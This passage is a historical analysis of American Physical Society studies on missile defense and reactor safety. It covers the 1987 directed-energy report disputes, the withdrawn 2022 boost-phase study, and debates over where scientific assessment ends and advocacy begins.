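The study group arranged the technical criticisms under ten headings in its June response. Representative Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania and 50 colleagues asked Canavan to reply, and in November *Physics Today* printed the point-by-point exchange between Canavan and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the main source of each disagreement.

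| Issue | Canavan | Bloembergen and Patel | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of existing chemical lasers | More than 1 MW | Agreed | Real error |
| Chemical lasers in orbit | Within a factor of 3 of the power needed against current missiles | Need 20 times more power against future missiles | Different assumptions |
| Distance from satellite to missile | About 720 km on average | About 2,000 km | Different assumptions |
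| Warheads a shielded missile can carry | 30–50% of the usual number | 60–70% | Different assumptions |
| Spinning a missile to spread the heat | One turn per second is the least that would have any effect | One turn per second would help | Different assumptions |
| Missiles that burn out quickly | No significant disagreement | A "non-issue" | None left |
| Free-electron laser | 4 MW for each of many lasers | 1,000 MW for a single laser on the ground | Different assumptions |
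| Electricity for a neutral particle beam | 30–80 MW | 200 MW, after 1,000 MW in April | Unclear wording |
| Energy of an excimer laser pulse | 6 MJ | 100 MJ | Different assumptions |
| Peacetime power for each satellite | Up to tens of kilowatts, from solar panels | About 100 kW, from a reactor | Different assumptions |

The distance to the target shows how two competent physicists could disagree so widely. Canavan imagined 100 satellites, with their orbits chosen to concentrate them over the Soviet launch sites. Each would cover a circle about 740 kilometers in radius, and the average missile would be 520 kilometers away along the ground. With the satellites at an altitude of 500 kilometers, the average distance to the target would be:

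√(520² + 500²) ≈ 720 kilometers

Bloembergen and Patel used 2,000 kilometers, which corresponds to satellites about 1,000 kilometers up. Most of the people who had briefed the group assumed orbits of about that height. Because the intensity of a beam falls with the square of the distance, the choice changes the brightness the laser needs by a factor of almost eight:

(2,000 / 720)² ≈ 7.7

Neither side had made a mistake. Canavan could assume weaker lasers because he placed the satellites closer to their targets, and the authors objected that this also put the satellites closer to Soviet weapons. They regarded 500 kilometers as the lowest plausible altitude and paired it with ranges of about 1,000 kilometers. At that range, the two sides' estimates would have differed only by a factor of two.

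The most misleading comparison involved the free-electron laser. Canavan calculated that a 4-megawatt visible-light laser with a 4-meter mirror would be about as bright as a 20-megawatt chemical laser with a 10-meter mirror. His result agrees with the formula for brightness, since the shorter wavelength makes up for the lower power and smaller mirror. At 40 percent efficiency, the visible-light laser would need 10 megawatts of electricity, one hundredth of the group's figure of 1,000 megawatts.

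But the 1,000 megawatts referred to a single ground laser with relay mirrors, which would have to attack all the missiles itself. Bloembergen and Patel said that such a laser would need the combined power of the 50 lasers Canavan assumed, and at least five times more because the long path would spread and weaken the beam:

4 megawatts × 50 × 5 = 1,000 megawatts

This accounts for the whole gap. The authors and Canavan still disagreed about which design made more sense. The authors said that SDIO's own planners had rejected using many small ground lasers, partly because clouds would force the country to build five to seven for each one it could use. Canavan replied that SDIO had told a House hearing in September that there was no basis for assuming a single laser must attack every missile.

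For the neutral particle beam, the group's wording was at fault. The billion watts in its April summary was for "electrically driven" weapons in space generally, with particle accelerators as the example. Wood and Canavan did the calculation for a beam of 0.1 amperes at 100 million volts:

0.1 amperes × 100 million volts = 10 megawatts

An accelerator would need about three times that much electricity, or 30 megawatts. The authors' later estimate was 200 megawatts, within a range of 100 to 1,000 that depended on distance and the time between shots. Canavan then tried a higher energy of 250 million electron volts and got about 80 megawatts. By then the disagreement had shrunk from a factor of 30 to a factor of two and a half.

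The dispute over shielding also narrowed once the two sides compared their inputs. The group's example had divided six tons of protective material among a missile's stages in proportion to their mass. Canavan objected that a coating has to be distributed by surface area, which would put more of it on the upper stages, where each extra kilogram reduces the payload most. The group accepted his arithmetic but not his use of six tons. It had based its laser requirements on a coating of 1 gram per square centimeter, which would weigh only three tons if it covered the missile evenly. Canavan's coating was twice as thick, so his missile had to give up roughly twice as many warheads to carry it.

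Of the disputes over the report's numbers, the one about how much power satellites would need in peacetime was the most political and had the least to do with physics. In May, Representative Henry Hyde sent his colleagues a letter headed "Falsehood flies on falcon's wings", with a magazine column that accused the group of overstating this power by a factor of 30. Physics Today put the difference at a factor of about two. The group later defended only the bottom of its range of 100 to 700 kilowatts, against SDIO's 50. It still wanted nuclear reactors, because large solar panels would be easy to hit and radiation would degrade them over ten years in orbit.

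A careless phrase about a mirror led to a separate accusation. The group had written that the "total system cost" of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror was about $1.2 billion. It meant the cost of the whole telescope, but a reader could easily have misunderstood. The mirror itself had cost $5 million to make. Russell Seitz attacked the figure in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. Canavan cited the letter when he wrote in the November debate of calculations that were off by factors of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. The two mirror figures differ by a factor of only 240. The group angrily rejected the charge, but it also printed both costs in the journal version.

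### The excimer calculation

The largest error that Wood and Canavan alleged, a factor of 160, concerned excimer lasers, which would destroy a missile with a sudden blow and not by heating it slowly. Canavan took two numbers from the body of the report. A pulse has to deliver 5 kilojoules to each square centimeter of the target, and the smallest spot for which the group's formula worked had a radius of 10 centimeters. The energy on the target is therefore:

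5 kJ/cm² × π × (10 cm)² ≈ 1,570 kJ, or about 1.6 megajoules

The group assumed that only a quarter of the energy would reach the missile, so the laser would have to produce about 6 megajoules. In the summary, the group had specified at least 100 megajoules.

The group gave two different answers. In June, Patel told Physics Today that Canavan had used the wrong part of the report, because the section he quoted dealt with X-rays. Patel admitted that the group should have said so in the heading and that Canavan had "caught us out here." The table of contents partly supports this, since the section directly follows one on the impulse from X-rays. But Canavan said in November that he had given the group the calculation himself, at a briefing in August 1985, and had presented it as one for excimer lasers.

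By then Bloembergen and Patel were relying on another argument, about the size of the spot. Ten centimeters, they wrote, was the smallest spot that would give a valid result in a laboratory test. It did not describe what a laser could achieve in battle, after its beam had climbed through the atmosphere and bounced off mirrors in space. They expected a spot of between 30 centimeters and 1 meter, with an area at least 10 to 20 times Canavan's. That would require about 25 megajoules on the missile:

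25 megajoules × 4 = 100 megajoules at the laser

This answer is better than the first because it would hold even if Canavan was right about where the formula came from. An energy per square centimeter gives a total only once someone chooses an area, and Canavan had chosen the smallest area the formula allowed. But the group's figure was less firm than its summary suggested. If the group meant a radius, as Canavan did, a 30-centimeter spot would need about 14 megajoules on the target and 57 at the laser. A 1-meter spot would need more than 600 at the laser. "At least 100" was a reasonable choice within a wide range, and the group could have explained how it chose that figure.

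The energy per pulse accounted for a factor of 16 in the factor of 160. The other factor of ten came from the number of lasers, because the group assumed a single laser firing ten times a second, while Canavan divided the work among ten lasers that each fired once a second. His ten lasers together would have needed 60 megawatts, so the two power estimates for the whole defense differed by a factor of about 16.

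By the end, both sides agreed that the basic equations were sound. Bloembergen and Patel said the most important remaining dispute was over the size of the spot. Settling it would have required sending a powerful beam through the air and off a mirror in orbit, which nobody had done.

### Did errors in one direction show bias?

Seitz, Wood and Canavan gave great weight to the pattern. If a neutral group makes ten independent mistakes, each as likely to favor the defense as to count against it, the chance that all ten will count against it is 1 in 1,024, so such a result would be good evidence of a slant.

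This calculation does not fit the ten issues. Only one was an error the authors conceded, and most of the rest were choices on which experts could disagree. The choices were also not independent, since the group's high figures for both the free-electron and excimer lasers followed from its decision to consider one large laser on the ground, and its assumption about distance affected several other estimates.

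Wood and Canavan had also looked for numbers that made defense seem harder than it was. They had no reason to look for numbers that made it seem easier, so any list they made would be one-sided even if the report was not. Bloembergen and Patel believed that many scientists, including some who worked on SDI, thought the conclusions too optimistic, but nobody in the November exchange argued this.

The history of the laser figure suggests that some of the pessimism came from military secrecy rather than from the group members' opinions of the program. Secrecy tends to hide the best recent results, so a group that has to replace secret figures with published ones will often understate what engineers can do. In this case the group had started with the higher figure, and SDIO had removed it.

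The report included a graph of air drag on decoys that favored the defense, which a group determined to make defense look hopeless could have left out. Wood and Canavan used the graph to argue that a Soviet missile with fast-burning engines would have to keep its warheads together until it reached an altitude of about 90 miles. A neutral particle beam could reach down to about 70 miles, so it would have about 12 seconds to strike.

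The complaint about the summary has more substance. It contained a laser figure that the body contradicted, a time estimate that SDIO could not find any analysis to support, and a power requirement that the authors later reworded. All three made the weapons look further off. Three cases do not establish a motive, but the summary is the part of a report that most needs someone to check every sentence against the chapters. Bloembergen and Patel answered the charge of politics by pointing out that the members had agreed unanimously despite widely differing political views. That makes a deliberate slant less likely, but the whole group could still have overlooked a mistake.

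### The critics' access to print

The critics had plenty of outlets by September 1987, when Teller made the complaint about refused papers that Bloembergen answered. Los Alamos had published Canavan's 70-page paper in May, the *Congressional Record* had printed an analysis by Wood and Canavan on 20 May, and a paper by Canavan and Seitz was due in *Nature*. Seitz was also arguing with Robert Park, the head of the society's Washington office, in *The Scientist*. His reply to Park, *The APS Report*, also argued for a new federally funded research center to support SDI.

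The critics had nowhere to publish their objections alongside the report. Canavan thanked the society and *Physics Today* for the November debate and added that finding a proper forum had been a problem. The debate appeared almost seven months after the release, when most newspapers had lost interest. If the July journal supplement had carried his paper and the group's reply, readers would have had both sides' assumptions four months sooner, and the group would have looked more confident in its report.

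After the reactor study, the society had its reviewers write about it publicly again. In July 1976, the three reviewers, Panofsky, Bethe and Weisskopf, published a joint letter about the study in *Physics Today* with Chien-Shiung Wu, who had been president of the society when the report came out. In 1987, however, most of the technical answers came from the authors themselves, so readers had to choose between the people who had produced the numbers and the person attacking them.

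### The report that the society withdrew

In February 2022 the APS released a study of whether the United States could stop nuclear missiles from North Korea. Nine reviewers had read it, but the society later withdrew it because of two errors in the section on boost-phase defense. The society published a revised edition in February 2025.

The group had assessed several systems, including one that Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol of MIT had been promoting. Drones carrying fast rockets would patrol over the sea near North Korea. When a satellite detected a launch, a drone would fire a rocket to hit the missile while its engines were still burning. In *Technical Refinements in Design Features of the Airborne Patrol* (2018), Garwin and Postol had told members of Congress that everything depended on how well this interceptor performed. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven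 capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) quoted the group's warning about a "severe reach-versus-time challenge", meaning that the interceptor has only a few minutes to cover hundreds of kilometers. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), the group concluded that interceptors launched from land, ships or aircraft were "unable to defend the entire continental United States."

In *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, Garwin (2022) identified one of the errors. He wrote that the group had presented results for an interceptor with a speed of 5 kilometers per second but had calculated them for one that could not reach 4. He and Postol explained the discrepancy to congressional staff and at least one member of Congress on 27 May 2022. Garwin left open whether the group had done this on purpose and offered no evidence that it had. The second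 error is less clear, because Garwin described only this one in detail and the society's technical note on the new calculations did not list the old mistakes.

By a rough calculation, an interceptor that is 1 kilometer per second too slow loses about 170 kilometers of reach. The group assumed that an interceptor could leave 65 seconds after the launch of a Hwasong-15, a North Korean missile with liquid fuel, and had to hit the missile by 260 seconds, which leaves 195 seconds of flight. The interceptor spends the first 50 seconds accelerating, so it covers about as much distance as it would in 170 seconds at full speed. The drones would have to stay 100 to 200 kilometers off the coast to be safe from North Korean air defenses, so losing 170 kilometers of reach could decide whether the system worked.

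The mistake may have come from confusion about the definition of burnout speed. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) defines an interceptor's burnout speed as the speed it actually reaches, after losses to gravity and air resistance. Without those losses, the new 5-kilometer-per-second model would reach 5.56 kilometers per second. Confusing the two speeds would therefore overstate the interceptor's performance by about half a kilometer per second. That alone would not explain Garwin's figure, but a rocket fired from sea level loses considerably more speed than one fired from a drone at an altitude of 15 kilometers.

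Four members of the study group redid the calculations for the revised edition, this time publishing them in a journal first, as *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* (Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2024). The new results reversed part of the old conclusion. The American Physical Society now found that if North Korean air defenses reached only 100 kilometers out to sea, drones with 5-kilometer-per-second interceptors could defend the entire continental United States against a Hwasong-15. With 4-kilometer-per-second interceptors, they could protect the Midwest and the West Coast but not the Northeast. The original error had hidden this difference in coverage, which was the one Garwin and Postol cared about.

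The new finding has its own weak points. The defenders would have to fire as soon as they had calculated the missile's path, with no time to decide. If North Korean air defenses reached 200 kilometers, almost none of the sea would be both safe and close enough to fire from. The faster interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers into the missile, weighs only 35 kilograms, compared with 60 for the slower one's. The American Physical Society acknowledged that the modelers had chosen these weights without checking whether such a light vehicle would work. Garwin had written that the final approach and collision needed more attention than he and Postol had been able to give them.

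Garwin's older complaint about the society's 2004 boost-phase study was that it had presented a favorable result as an unfavorable one, as Seitz thought the 1987 group had done in its summary. He did not dispute its arithmetic there. The 2004 group had written that defending the whole country against North Korean liquid-fuel missiles might be feasible with interceptors substantially faster than those usually proposed. Garwin had proposed such an interceptor in 1999, a 40,000-pound rocket with a speed of about 8 kilometers per second, and he asked whether the group had even read his plan.

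In 2022, as in 1987, people who had argued for the weapons found the mistake after the official reviewers had missed it. They had the strongest reason to look and already knew what the numbers should be. The 1987 group had to change one figure, which it already had in another chapter, and did so in three months. The 2022 group had to recalculate its results, which took three years, and for much of that time the society had no valid report on boost-phase defense.

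In October 2022 Garwin noted that North Korea had never tested a long-range missile with solid fuel, which burns faster and leaves less time to intercept. By the time of the revised edition, North Korea had tested one, the Hwasong-18. Its engines burn for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the Hwasong-15, and an interceptor would have only 100 seconds to reach it. The society calculated that if North Korea launched the missile from the north of the country toward Boston, even a 5-kilometer-per-second interceptor could not reach it in time from any safe position.

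## Where technical assessment ends and advocacy begins

The study group could correct its laser figure in the journal, but it had less control over how the society used its findings. On 24 April 1987, the day after the report came out, the APS Council adopted its own statement on SDI, urging "no early commitment" to deployment. The society released the statement on the same page as a summary of the study, and most of the study group's members publicly objected.

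### How the Council came to speak

The Council had taken contested positions before. In the late 1970s it voted to boycott states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional amendment guaranteeing women equal rights. Members argued about the vote in letters to Physics Today (1979). One wrote of a deep sense of outrage. Another answered that sexism kept women out of physics, so opposing it served the society's purpose of advancing physics.

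The pressure to speak on SDI began before the study group had finished a draft. In a letter of November 1985, printed in Physics Today as *APS and SDI* (1986), Jay Orear of Cornell asked the Council to warn the public without waiting for its experts. He distinguished a limited missile defense, like those Presidents Johnson and Nixon had planned, from the shield President Reagan was describing, which was supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Orear called the shield a scientific hoax. He also argued that keeping quiet was not neutral, because if the society appointed a study group without first warning the public, people would conclude that physicists thought the shield might work.

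Michael Fisher, a Council member, introduced Orear's motion on 26 January 1986. After a long discussion, the Council adopted a substitute motion from Thomas Moss, the chairman of POPA, to set up a committee that would consider whether a statement was desirable and, if so, draft one. The Council kept returning to the subject and deciding to wait for the study.

Waiting was sensible. Orear proposed saying that no amount of effort could produce a defense good enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete while the Soviet Union stayed in the arms race. That was easier to justify than it sounds, because he meant a defense against every means of delivery, not only missiles. But many readers would have taken it as a judgment on missile defense in general, and 15 months later the society's own experts reported that they could not tell whether beam weapons would be good enough.

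When the Council did speak, it claimed a "public responsibility" to raise concerns that went beyond the study. It probably spoke for most members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, had hired a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the society's directory. Physics Today (1986) reported that, by 54 percent to 29 percent, they thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, although many saw merit in parts of it. Still, the Council had not asked the members, and a large minority disagreed.

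### The open letter and Fitch's reply

Fourteen of the 17 people named on the study signed an open letter to Val Fitch, the APS president, which *Physics Today* printed in October 1987. Both co-chairmen signed, as did all five members from the armed forces and military laboratories. Edwin Salpeter, Andrew Sessler and Charles Hebel did not.

Avizonis and colleagues objected that the Council had put half a page of their findings above its own views on SDI. They did not argue that those views were wrong or that the Council had no right to an opinion. The Council had noted that its concerns went beyond the study, but the signers did not think a disclaimer would prevent confusion. They did not want to be associated with statements on "matters neither we nor they studied", and urged members to read the report itself.

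The layout was especially awkward for the signers from military laboratories. They had agreed to a technical finding, which the society was now using to introduce an argument against deploying what some of their colleagues were trying to build. SDIO pointed out that the Council had not consulted at least several members of the group.

Fitch sympathized, agreeing that it might have been better not to restate the study's conclusions, and said the society had always meant the report to stand alone. But he saw no evidence that the press had confused the report with the statement. The study had received extensive coverage, while he had seen only one reference to the statement, in a column by Flora Lewis in the *New York Times* on 7 July.

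He was right about the newspapers, but other readers did connect them. On 19 May Seitz told House Republicans that the report had apparently become the Council's official opinion. Two days later the Heritage Foundation's Holmes used the statement to attack the study.

Even the society's own members got a muddled account. In July the newsletter of its Forum on Physics and Society listed four things that "the Study Group found", but all four sentences came from the Council's statement, not from the group's report. The newsletter also shortened the Council's conclusion so that "no early commitment" followed directly from the gap in technology. The Council's statement had first drawn a different conclusion from the gap, about arms control and security planning.

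### Wilson's six months

Richard Wilson of Harvard thought the Council had failed to separate assessment (establishing the facts) from management (deciding what to do about them). In his letter, he described presenting to the NRC his own APS study on how much radioactive material a severe reactor accident would release.

The NRC's chairman asked Wilson four times whether to change the requirements for emergency planning. Each time Wilson replied that his group had not considered the question in detail and did not want to give an opinion. He said that individual members did have opinions, and that he and others would be happy to give theirs personally the next day. For another six months he made no public comment on nuclear power that went beyond the report. He thought a society should wait at least as long before issuing a political statement, so that other people could read the report first.

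Under this arrangement, the chairman only had to wait a day for the advice, and he would then know that it came from Wilson and not from the APS. Wilson thought the report was widely read because of his silence, but he couldn't know how many people would have read it otherwise.

Wilson's six-month wait is harder to defend as a general rule. Gwynne reported in 1987 that the administration had recently decided to move rapidly toward deploying simple forms of SDI. Under Wilson's rule, the Council would have had to stay silent until late October, and by then the government might have committed itself to deployment. Wilson could wait because he had offered the regulator his private views immediately, but the Council had no equivalent way of advising the public.

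Fitch accepted part of Wilson's criticism. He wrote that people who wanted to discredit a report could always find a way, but that the timing of the Council's statement may have made it easier.

Seitz wanted a stricter rule, under which scientific societies would do all they could to avoid political positions on national issues. He thought scientists had other ways to express political views, and he used one himself by speaking to the House Republicans as an individual. But he also reminded them that he had been president of the APS and of the National Academy of Sciences, so even under his rule, individuals could still use a society's prestige in politics.

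### Which conclusions rested on physics

In the last weeks of 1987, John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, drafted a letter to Fitch for several people to sign. According to the draft, some of them had thought the Council regarded its conclusions as scientific consequences of the study, and the 14 authors' protest had surprised them. McCarthy asked the Council to identify which conclusions depended solely on physics and engineering, and where its members had acted as citizens with their own views about the Soviet Union and the best American negotiating position. He respected both kinds of judgment but wanted to know "which is which". Only drafts of the letter are known, and he may never have sent it.

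It was a good question, and a comparison of the statement with the study goes some way toward answering it.

| What the Council wrote | What the study group had examined | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Beam weapons need to perform far better than they do now | The main subject of the report | Physics and engineering |
| Even a very small share of warheads getting through would cause unprecedented death and suffering | Outside the study | Known effects of nuclear weapons |
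| An effective defense is likely to take decades, "if ever" | Beam weapons only, with no substantial deployment foreseen before 2000 | A forecast about many technologies |
| Building prototypes or deploying parts too early risks enormous waste | A warning about forcing immature technology into engineering tests | Engineering experience, and a view of what the money is worth |
| SDI should not control security planning or arms control | Outside the study | Political and strategic judgment |
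| The country should make no early commitment to deployment | Outside the study | Political and strategic judgment |

The Council's weakest step was from the first row to the last. It based its advice on the large gap between existing technology and what an effective defense would need. But the study had measured that gap for beam weapons, and an early deployment would have relied on kinetic-energy interceptors. Physics Today reported Wood's complaint that the Council had passed judgment without any technical study of its own. He was right about interceptors. Other people had analyzed them, but the Council cited only its own group's work.

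A narrower claim would have been much easier to support. The Council could have cited evidence on interceptors to argue that no system deployable soon would protect the US population from a large Soviet attack. Supporters of SDI could have accepted that and still wanted an early deployment, for example to protect missile silos or to gain an advantage in negotiations. The Council's advice depended on rejecting those aims, but the Council did not explain why it rejected them.

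### Is a study without a recommendation advocacy?

The Council plainly advocated a policy. The study group did not, but people could still use its finding in a political argument. When experts report that nobody has enough information to judge a weapon, they give anyone about to decide on it a reason to delay. Gwynne drew this inference, writing that the report called the rush to deploy into question. He thought the episode showed how narrow the line was between science and policy based on that science.

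The political scientist Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) sets out a widely used scheme for sorting such cases. His online introduction to the scheme, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that experts can play. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. An honest broker sets out the choices and may add new ones. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) explains that the honest broker leaves decision makers to narrow the choices according to their own values.

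Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He mainly criticizes the "stealth issue advocate", who presents advocacy as if it were science. He also thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because a single person has biases and rarely knows everything relevant.

The directed-energy group mostly acted as a science arbiter, although no decision maker had asked it the question. The reactor group was closer to an honest broker when it described five options for safety research, and became an advocate when it advised spending more on two of them. The Council was an open advocate, since it called its advice a judgment. But it came close to stealth advocacy when it introduced that advice with the study's findings, because readers could easily think the advice followed from the physics.

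Pielke defines an advocate partly by the desire to reduce choice, which makes his scheme hard to apply because readers cannot see what an expert desires. Reducing choice is also not always advocacy. The directed-energy group's finding about how air affects particle beams ruled out some uses of the weapon, regardless of what the members thought of SDI.

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who studies how governments use science, made a more basic objection in a review for American Scientist (2008). She argued that the line between factual and political questions moves as people learn more. She also thought experts sometimes serve the public best by narrowing a debate. Britain's Warnock commission, for example, proposed in 1984 that researchers be allowed to experiment on embryos only up to 14 days old. The limit combined biology with ethics, and people with opposing values could accept it. In her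 view, scientists go wrong when they treat the values built into their methods as facts, which hides those values from public debate.

Other sociologists have studied how experts draw the line. In 1983 Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from other activities, often to protect their authority. The quarrel over the Council statement fits this description. Seitz wanted to keep the whole society out of advocacy, Wilson wanted to keep the report separate from it for six months, and the Council thought a disclaimer was enough. Stephen Hilgartner compared the National Academy of Sciences' reports to stage performances, in which the audience sees the agreed text but not the arguments behind it. The directed-energy group presented a unanimous report, but Avizonis publicly doubted the ten-year figure the next day, which gave readers a glimpse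 of those arguments.

Some critics would give up the ideal of neutral advice. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, favors the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". Such an analyst accepts that all analysis serves some interests more than others, but tries to help people solve a shared problem rather than to win. This is more candid than claiming to have no values, but it would have suited the APS badly in 1987, when the study's usefulness depended on supporters and opponents of SDI trusting the same numbers.

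Jasanoff's own, more practical suggestion is that experts act as honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, disclosing the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. The directed-energy group could have done this by giving the laser power required at several satellite altitudes, and for defending missile silos as well as the whole country. Readers could then have seen how much each assumption mattered before the critics pointed it out.

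### Where the two studies crossed the line

Motives are hidden, so it is better to judge a report by its text. A conclusion counts as assessment if a reader who wants the opposite policy, but accepts the report's evidence and stated assumptions, would still have to accept it. If that reader could reasonably reject it because of different values, it is at least partly advocacy. Sponsors can therefore choose a study's question for political reasons, as both groups' sponsors arguably did, and the study can still produce an answer that readers should accept whatever policy they prefer.

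The standard of success is harder to keep neutral. Physics Today reported that the directed-energy group used "defense of the entire nation" as its standard. If an enemy launched 10,000 warheads and the defense stopped 99 percent of them, the remaining hundred could destroy the country's largest cities, so the defense would have failed at the task Reagan set. But if the aim was to save enough American missiles to retaliate, the same defense would be a great success.

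The group handled this fairly well by taking the standard from the president's speech, stating it, and noting that other missions would demand less. Patel was even clearer at the press conference, where he said that "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means", according to Physics Today. But in its summary of the findings, the Council wrote only of an "effective" defense and left out the standard.

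The reactor group did worse on this test. Its best-known conclusion was that it found no basis for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, but it did not define what would count as substantial. Two people could accept the same probability of a core melt and still disagree about whether to be concerned, so the conclusion fails. The group's recalculation of cancer deaths passes, because the NRC could check the exposure figures and largely accepted the correction, even though it remained more confident than the group about reactor safety.

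The two groups also faced similar uncertainty. Nobody could show whether emergency cooling would work in a large reactor or whether beam weapons would work in space, but someone still had to decide what the country should do in the meantime. By reporting no basis for short-range concern, the reactor group in effect let the plants keep running until critics could show they were dangerous. In 1987 the Council instead put the burden of proof on SDI's supporters, and wanted no commitment until they could show that it would work.

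There are good reasons to treat the cases differently. The reactors existed, supplied electricity and had no large radioactive releases on record, while the weapons had yet to be built. But those reasons involve risks and benefits as well as physics. A former Los Alamos physicist, whose letter also appeared beside that of Avizonis and colleagues, weighed the risks of SDI the opposite way. If he was wrong about its feasibility, he wrote, the country would merely miss a goal, but if its opponents were wrong, the Soviets might achieve an effective defense first. He thought you could predict almost anyone's position on SDI from what they assumed about the Soviet Union.

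The directed-energy group avoided assigning the burden of proof. When a newspaper asked Petras Avizonis whether SDI was a good idea, he answered that the country should do it if it was effective, which nobody yet knew. He compared technology to a gate that the country had to pass through before it could decide, and said the report described what that would take. Jasanoff would point out that people had to make some decisions, such as how much to spend on research, before they knew whether the technology would work. The group came closest to giving advice when it warned against rushing an immature weapon into engineering tests. A supporter of SDI could accept that haste was risky and still think the risk worth taking, so the warning counts as technical assessment, though only narrowly.

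The reactor group's recommendations go beyond technical assessment. The group made them openly and many were sensible, but whether a stockpile of iodine pills is worth $1 million depends on what else the money could buy. The advice to spend more on research also suited scientists better than taxpayers. Judged by its text alone, the 1975 reactor study contains more advocacy than the 1987 missile defense study.

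The separation between findings and advice clearly failed on the Council's page. The page made the findings harsher by leaving out the group's acknowledgment of substantial progress, but milder by dropping the phrase "even in the best of circumstances" from the estimate of a decade or more. The larger fault was that it presented the advice and the findings under one heading, as the work of one author, so a reader who rejected the advice had a reason to distrust the findings too.

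## What the studies changed

A policy change that followed an APS study was not necessarily caused by it, because in both disputes other critics were already at work and the government was already changing course. The studies' effects are better judged against what would have happened if the society had kept quiet, and those effects differed across official analysis, budgets, program design and public argument. The reactor study most clearly affected official analysis, while the directed-energy study mostly affected the public argument.

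### The cancer estimates in WASH-1400

Six months after Lewis's group criticized the draft of WASH-1400, the NRC published a final version with much higher estimates of delayed cancers. The new figures were close to the group's own. In its summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission predicted 170 cancer deaths a year from an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year. Over 30 years, that makes:

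170 × 30 = 5,100 deaths

Lewis's group had estimated about 10,000 deaths for an accident twice as likely, while the draft had probably implied a few hundred. The gap between the two sides' estimates had narrowed from a factor of 25 or more to a factor of about two.

The APS group was one of many critics, though. The NRC received about 90 letters on the draft, and the comments ran to more than 1,800 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club had attacked the draft in November 1974, five months before the APS report. According to *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974), they put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at over 400 times the official figure. In the final version, Rasmussen's team thanked its critics only as a group.

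The content of the correction suggests, but does not prove, that the APS group influenced the NRC. The group had drawn attention to people who would go on living on lightly contaminated land, and the NRC's main correction, for radioactive cesium, raised the estimated dose to those people. But anyone who checked the draft's dose calculation could have found the cesium error, so the NRC would probably have raised its estimate anyway. The group most likely made the correction harder to avoid by giving the NRC a complete alternative estimate to answer.

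The correction would have done little to change most readers' impression of the report. In the summary, the NRC compared the 170 deaths a year with the 17,000 cancers that normally occur each year among 10 million people, and wrote that the increase should not be discernible. The report's famous graphs still left out delayed deaths.

### The review of 1978

A House subcommittee opened four days of hearings on nuclear energy on 28 April 1975, the day Lewis's group released its report. The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs published the hearings as *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975). Morris Udall of Arizona sat on that committee and was its chairman by 1977. After holding hearings on WASH-1400 that March, he told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history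 that the NRC published, recounts that Udall wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, offered a technical review instead.

The NRC appointed a seven-member review group led by Lewis and deliberately included both past critics and past defenders of WASH-1400. Robert Budnitz and Frank von Hippel had served with Lewis on the APS study. The other four members came from Brookhaven, Caltech, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electric utilities' research institute.

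Their main finding, that the error bounds were too narrow, matched the APS group's doubts of three years earlier. The reviewers were harsher about how the NRC had handled its critics. Lewis and colleagues found that the calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them, and that part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality." They put some of the blame on the critics. Anything written about reactor safety counted as a peer comment, so the responsible comments were hard to pick out from the rest. One responsible comment objected to the control-rod calculation. The reviewers called that calculation indefensible and thought the staff should have given it up long before.

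They did not agree about everything. Some thought that accidents nobody had yet imagined could raise the estimated risk by only a small factor. Von Hippel doubted that analysts could ever show that the chance of a core melt in such a complex machine was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received WASH-1400, to stop using the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on them. But it kept the fault trees and event trees and supported their wider use.

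The *New York Times* reported this under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study." Lewis said on the "Nuclear Reactors" episode of *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty, not necessarily the risk. But readers of the headline could easily have concluded that reactors were more dangerous than the government had claimed, which Lewis had been careful not to say.

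Without the APS study, Udall would probably still have complained about the summary, and the NRC would have had to appoint someone to lead a review. But it might not have appointed Lewis, whose main qualification was that he had already led an independent study of reactor safety. The review went further than the APS study because the reviewers had a year, the cooperation of the NRC's staff, and a charter that covered the probabilities Lewis's first group had lacked the resources to check.

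### Three Mile Island and the old recommendations

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, although the controls indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve while the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

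The official study, WASH-1400, had identified small leaks, transients and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, the reviewers had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The 1975 group had also wanted better control rooms and more simulator training, but it had concentrated on emergency cooling after a large pipe break. WASH-1400 was the better guide on this point, because it found that such breaks mattered less than most engineers had assumed.

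The accident does not show that the official probability was too low. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having at least one in the first 400 reactor-years was about 2 percent:

400 / 20,000 = 0.02

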